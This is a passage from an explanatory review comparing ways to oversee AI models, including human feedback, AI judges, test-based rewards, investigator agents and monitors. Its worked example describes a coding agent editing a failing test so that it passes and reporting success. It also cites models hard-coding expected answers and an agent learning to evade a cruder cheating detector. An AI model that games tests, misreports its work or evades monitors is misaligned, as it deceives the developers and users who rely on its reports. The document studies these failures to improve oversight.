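Even if every assumption holds, the bound applies only to a long-run average. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a crowd, with a target of staying at least 2 metres from the nearest person on average. At the slowest rate of adjustment, the robot averaged 3.3 metres and still collided with someone. Faster adjustment prevented collisions in that simulation, but this kind of controller learns from failures, so some must happen first. If the thorough patch in the worked example were harmful every time, a controller starting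 with λ at 0 would accept it five times before switching, then accept the patch again after ten safe steps.

That may be tolerable for careless code that someone can fix, but it doesn't protect against a single irreversible disaster, such as an agent deleting a company's records and their backups, because λ rises only afterwards. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that CCO is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend separate monitoring of individual actions. *Conformal Policy Control* describes a way to set the limits earlier, using data from a policy known to be safe to decide how far a new one may depart from it. This avoids relying entirely on the new policy's mistakes to set the limits, but it still allows a tolerated level of risk above zero.

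### The people who receive the alerts

A developer can require a person's approval before a system takes an irreversible action. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that routine use of agents weakens the abilities people need to review such actions. When an agent repeatedly asks for permission and almost every request is harmless, people begin to approve requests without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

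Loss of skill is a slower problem. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as machines handle more, but still have to take over in the rare and difficult cases. Someone who has stopped writing code will find it harder to spot a subtle flaw in an agent's patch. There is still only limited evidence that people who supervise AI agents are losing skills in this way. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on evidence from older forms of automation, studies of chatbot users and programmers' own accounts, and the brain recordings they cite come from people writing essays.

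Poor approvals can also feed back into training. If a developer treats each approval as a sign of good work, and tired reviewers approve short, confident summaries more readily than plans that list their own risks, training will favour the confident summaries. Reviewers will then have even less to question. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility without measuring it, but the thumbs-up signal in OpenAI's GPT-4o update carried a similar risk.

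They propose many remedies, among them:

- asking for approval only when an action has serious consequences, and leaving routine checks to software;
- having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation;
- planting known errors among the requests, and giving reviewers a break or retraining if they miss them;
- rotating reviewers between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI;
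- keeping people who benefit from an approval out of the decision.

Planted errors are especially useful because real ones may be too rare to show whether reviewers are still paying attention. If a reviewer misses 8 of 20 planted errors, the developer has direct evidence that the reviewer's approval is unreliable. But tracking reviewers this closely is workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results to judge reviewers' performance. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike systems that make them think harder before accepting a recommendation.

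An imperfect automated check can compensate for some human lapses. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that AI models should not be called unsafe for laboratories just because they identify fewer than 70% of hazards. If a person notices 80% of hazards, an AI system notices 70%, and their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard 6% of the time. If the person is tired and notices only half, adding the AI system reduces the share of hazards missed from 50% to 15%.

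These figures depend heavily on the person and the AI system making independent errors. If the AI caught only a quarter of the hazards that the person missed, 15% would still get past both, compared with 20% for the person alone. People may also check less carefully when they know that something else is checking. With independent errors, the person's detection rate would have to fall from 80% to below 33% before the pair did worse than the person originally did alone. If the AI caught only a quarter of what the person missed, a fall to 73% would be enough.

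Frequent false alarms can cause such a fall, though Radpour treats them as a minor nuisance. The check is therefore most likely to add safety if it rarely interrupts and the reviewer records a judgement before seeing its result.

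## How do these methods compare with human feedback?

Researchers have tested only some of these methods directly against human feedback, usually by giving people and AI systems the same items to judge. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the largest such test on safety-related work, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet. The scores are close partly because the researchers looked for datasets on which a model scored below 70%.

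People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would score 78.0%. If their errors had been independent, that score would have been 87%. Sonnet's mistakes were more similar to those of Google's Gemini than either model's were to people's, so a second opinion from a person was potentially more useful than one from another model.

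In practice, it is hard to know which answer to believe. Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing in 260 configurations, using confidence, how consistently the model repeated its answer and other signals. Even when they picked the best rule for each configuration after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. People were also worse at catching the model's errors when they had AI help. When raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, they correctly answered 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help, while their overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers caution that this comparison doesn't prove the help caused the drop.

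In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had more success with fact-checking at Google DeepMind. An AI system with a search engine judged 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers and was right on 87.7%, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the system 60.5%. Giving people the final say on those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing them the evidence the system had found, without its verdict, raised it to 91.3%.

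The first gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose a confidence cut-off that worked best on these same sentences. The evidence also stopped helping once raters had more practice. Still, the experiment shows that people can improve on an AI system more accurate than they are if its confidence is a good guide to when their input will help. Sonnet's stated confidence was a weaker guide in the 2026 test, with an AUROC of 0.73.

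### Training on AI labels, and reviewing code

More accurate judgements don't necessarily produce a better model, so the trained models need to be compared too. In the classic test, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained small Google models on preference labels from either people or a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, and had people judge the results. The models tied on summaries, where people preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time, and on helpful conversation (52%). In tests of harmlessness, people rated 88% of answers from the model trained on AI labels harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

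The tie between AI and human feedback supports using AI judges only on tasks that people can already judge, since people evaluated the results. The AI labels also depended on human ones, because Lee and colleagues chose the AI judge's instructions by how well its answers matched people's. On summaries, the judge agreed with people 78% of the time, slightly above the 73 to 77% at which people agree with one another, but the researchers had kept only pairs on which people had a clear preference.

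*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared human reviews of code written by ChatGPT with those of CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained through RLHF to write critiques. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made naturally. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the bugs that contractors had deliberately inserted than the human reviewers did.

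CriticGPT invented more problems than people did. People who started from its critique wrote reviews about as thorough as the model's own but with fewer invented problems, so they mainly helped by removing false alarms. The programs were short. The researchers also did not train a model on the improved reviews, so the study can't show whether better reviews lead to a model that writes better code.

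No head-to-head test has compared preference training with investigator agents or runtime risk scores, the methods furthest from it. A fair test would spend the same budget on preference labels for one copy of a model and on finding and repairing failures in another, then compare how often each copy failed in real use. Without such a test, the best way to compare the methods is to examine how each would handle the same failure.

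### One failure under each method

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program that adds up invoices. One of the program's twelve tests fails because it expects 105 but gets 104. The agent can't find the mistake, so it changes the test to expect 104 and accurately reports that all twelve tests pass. An agent in Kezendirane's experiment could likewise remove difficult orders from its list and accurately report that everything left on the list was complete.

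A person comparing outputs might read this report next to one from another attempt, in which the agent admits that it couldn't fix the last test. Unless the person opens the test file, the false report of success looks better, and training will reward it. Someone who checks which files changed would probably spot the edit, but at 50 minutes per review, 1,000 runs would take about 830 hours, and an agent's work is often much longer than the programs CriticGPT reviewed.

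A reward based on running the tests gives this agent full marks, because it has changed the tests. In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used this kind of reward to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on whether its programs passed the visible tests. Of the passing solutions it wrote for new problems, 82 to 91% were cheats. The model could not edit the tests, so it cheated in other ways, such as writing the expected answers into its program. Its instructions permitted shortcuts, so we should not expect these rates in ordinary use.

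The developer can easily repair this reward by running the original tests from a protected copy, along with some that the agent has never seen. The invoice run then scores 0, the same as an honest failure. The agent gains nothing from the edit, but it isn't penalized for the misleading report either. Hidden tests can still be wrong. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found legitimate programs that failed a hidden test, and three programs by Anthropic's Claude Code that passed every test without solving the problem in general.

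An investigator agent works before release, so it would not encounter this particular run. What it finds depends on which tasks it tries. Gabor and colleagues saw OpenAI's Codex write expected answers into its program on 1 of 145 ordinary problems, but on 4 of 9 problems whose tests were faulty or rejected valid answers. At those rates, an investigator would need about 430 runs on ordinary problems for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, but only six on the faulty ones. The developer would learn that the agent cheats and what triggers the cheating, but not how often users will encounter it. The method requires computing for the runs and a person's time to read the findings.

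A runtime risk score might rise while the agent is stuck, then fall when the agent edits the tests so that they pass. If the predictor's training records count any run with passing tests as a success, the predictor will learn to associate edited tests with success. Editing the tests is one quick step, so it shows few of the signs of struggle that scores such as CURA's rely on. Scoring takes almost no compute, but somebody has to provide correctly labelled runs.

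Jiang and colleagues trained a score to detect cheating directly. It combines activation probes with simple features of the finished files and takes about 8 milliseconds. Among attempts at the same problem, its AUROC was 0.997, so it was not merely identifying hard problems. A version that used only internal states reached 0.949 three quarters of the way through the agent's last turn, though the researchers did not establish that a warning would come before the harmful edit. Performance fell to between 0.76 and 0.82 on edited tests when the detector had not been trained on any.

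A monitor that reads the whole trajectory has the best chance of catching this failure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that reward hacking depends on how the agent obtained its reward, which the reward alone doesn't show. Here the trajectory contains the edit and perhaps a sentence explaining it, which would make detection easier. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a monitor based on GPT-5.4 caught 82% of cheating runs at a 5% false-alarm rate when given the full trajectory, and 44% when given only actions and results. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that AI detectors relied too much on whether the user in the transcript seemed satisfied, as a user told that all twelve tests pass probably would, and that they dismissed some cheats as poor engineering.

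The easiest defence against a model altering its tests is to protect them and flag any change with a fixed rule, but this works only because developers already know about this form of cheating.

### Where people still decide

With these methods, people no longer rate each output, but they still make many other decisions. They write the principles for an AI judge, settle the wording of rubrics, and train some of the judges. CriticGPT, for example, learned from contractors who inserted bugs into programs and ranked critiques of the code. *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes an assistant that would help turn a question, such as whether a model is reward hacking, into a criterion that an experiment can test, but someone would still have to decide whether the criterion captured the question.

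Even the invoice example depends on a human definition. If the correct total was 104, the test was wrong and the user may have wanted the agent to change it. Gabor and colleagues accept that correcting a faulty test can be reasonable. They also don't count it as reward hacking when an agent deletes the test files after its correct program has passed, which Gemini did several times. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit to the tests as reward hacking, even when the final program is correct. The two definitions could give different cheating rates for the same runs.

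Labelled transcripts contain similar choices. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label 136,900 runs. One person, with help from an AI model, checked 305 of them and agreed with 97% of those labels. The researchers also had to decide whether a failed attempt to cheat should count as cheating. Most detectors trained only on successful cheating did worse than chance at recognising attempts in general, because their training had treated failed attempts as good behaviour. A small amount of human work can therefore determine what a detector flags across millions of runs.

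People also choose how much risk to accept. A developer can use a detector's measured accuracy to estimate how many failures it would miss and how many needless interruptions it would cause at each alarm threshold, but still has to decide whether a missed failure is worse than ten needless interruptions.

### Does this only move the problem?

A critic could argue that people who can't reliably judge outputs may be no better at judging rules, and that a bad rule affects every run. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do alignment research, training pressure concentrates their mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes as each other.

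The best reply is that people can judge a rule or a discovered failure more easily than they can judge every output. A developer can take a day to decide when an agent may edit tests, ask other people to object, and then apply the decision to a million runs. Reading those runs at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours. A discovered failure also shows the reviewer where to look. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who reviewed the answer with its critique found a serious flaw in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. Part of the difference arises because CriticGPT selects suspicious answers, which is also part of its purpose.

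This reply holds only if people receive something they can check for themselves. In Jain's experiment, raters improved when they saw evidence, but relied too heavily on the AI system when they also saw its verdict and confidence. For the invoice program, a reviewer should receive the old and new versions of the test, not just a message that the agent cheated. The reply is weakest for failures whose evidence takes as much expertise to understand as the original work. Rules also need exceptions. A blanket ban on editing tests would sometimes prevent a reasonable correction, since nine of the 154 problems in EvilGenie had tests that were faulty or rejected valid answers.

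### Why developers combine them

In a few areas, the alternatives replace human comparisons. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, and AI labels can replace human ones where the two largely agree. Most other methods serve a different purpose. A monitor can stop an agent without changing what the model has learned, and an investigator can find a failure that developers must then correct by training the model or changing the system. Neither gives a model a pleasant tone or teaches it which of two good explanations people find clearer.

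Shah and colleagues plan two lines of defence, training a model to behave well and limiting the harm if that training fails. A review by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, similarly concludes that RLHF still matters for agents but doesn't cover the risks of long tasks, outside tools and infrequent human checks.

The methods can also improve preference training. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied lie detectors that flag which answers need a more reliable human label. Adding AI labels to human ones does not always help, though. Lee and colleagues found that using both worked no better than using human labels alone. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports that correcting for the AI judge's bias works better than simply mixing the two kinds of label. For example, if people prefer the longer answer in 55% of pairs and the judge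 prefers it in 70% of the same pairs, a developer can estimate the judge's bias and adjust for it. Simple mixing would keep much of that bias.

Jiang and colleagues combined a program-checked reward with a detector:

reward = pass − λ × detector's score

Here "pass" is 1 or 0, the score runs from 0 to 1, and λ is the strength of the penalty. A solution that passes by cheating and gets the maximum score receives a reward of 1 − λ. With λ at 0.5, this is more than the 0 that an honest failure receives, and in one set of runs 81% of passing solutions were still cheats. With λ at 2 or 10, cheating fell to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%.

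The agent did not learn to evade that detector in runs of up to 360 steps, but it did evade a cruder one based on word frequencies. By step 240 the cruder detector's AUROC on the agent's passing solutions had dropped from 0.96 to 0.14, and cheats again made up 46% of passes in training. The detector that used internal states, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of the cheats. This supports keeping a second overseer out of training even when the first one seems to work.

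| Method | What is judged | Who or what judges | When it acts | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Two outputs | Paid raters or users | Training | Raters preferred a trained model to one over 100 times larger (Ouyang and colleagues) | Rewards work that only looks right |
| AI labels | Two outputs | A model following instructions | Training | People liked the results as much as those of RLHF (Lee and colleagues) | Training exploits the judge's errors |
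| Program-checked reward | A final answer or test result | A program | Training | 77.3% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for an AI judge (Kenton and colleagues) | Rewards only what it checks |
| Debate | Opposing arguments | A person or model | Training | Accuracy held up as training continued (Kenton and colleagues) | Debaters can exploit the judge |
| Investigator agent | Behaviour it provokes | A model with a rubric, then people | Before release | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours (Anthropic) | Real flaws may be harder to find |
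| Simulated deployment | Replies to real conversations | AI graders | Before release | Predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes (Williams and colleagues) | Misses very rare failures |
| Runtime risk score | The steps so far | A small predictor | During a run | Caught 42% of failures with 6.6% false alarms (Kumar and colleagues) | May detect hard tasks instead of bad runs |
| Monitor | The trajectory or internal states | A model or probe, then people | During or after a run | Caught nearly all reward hacking at 5% false alarms (Hall and Thompson) | False alarms swamp real ones when misbehaviour is rare |
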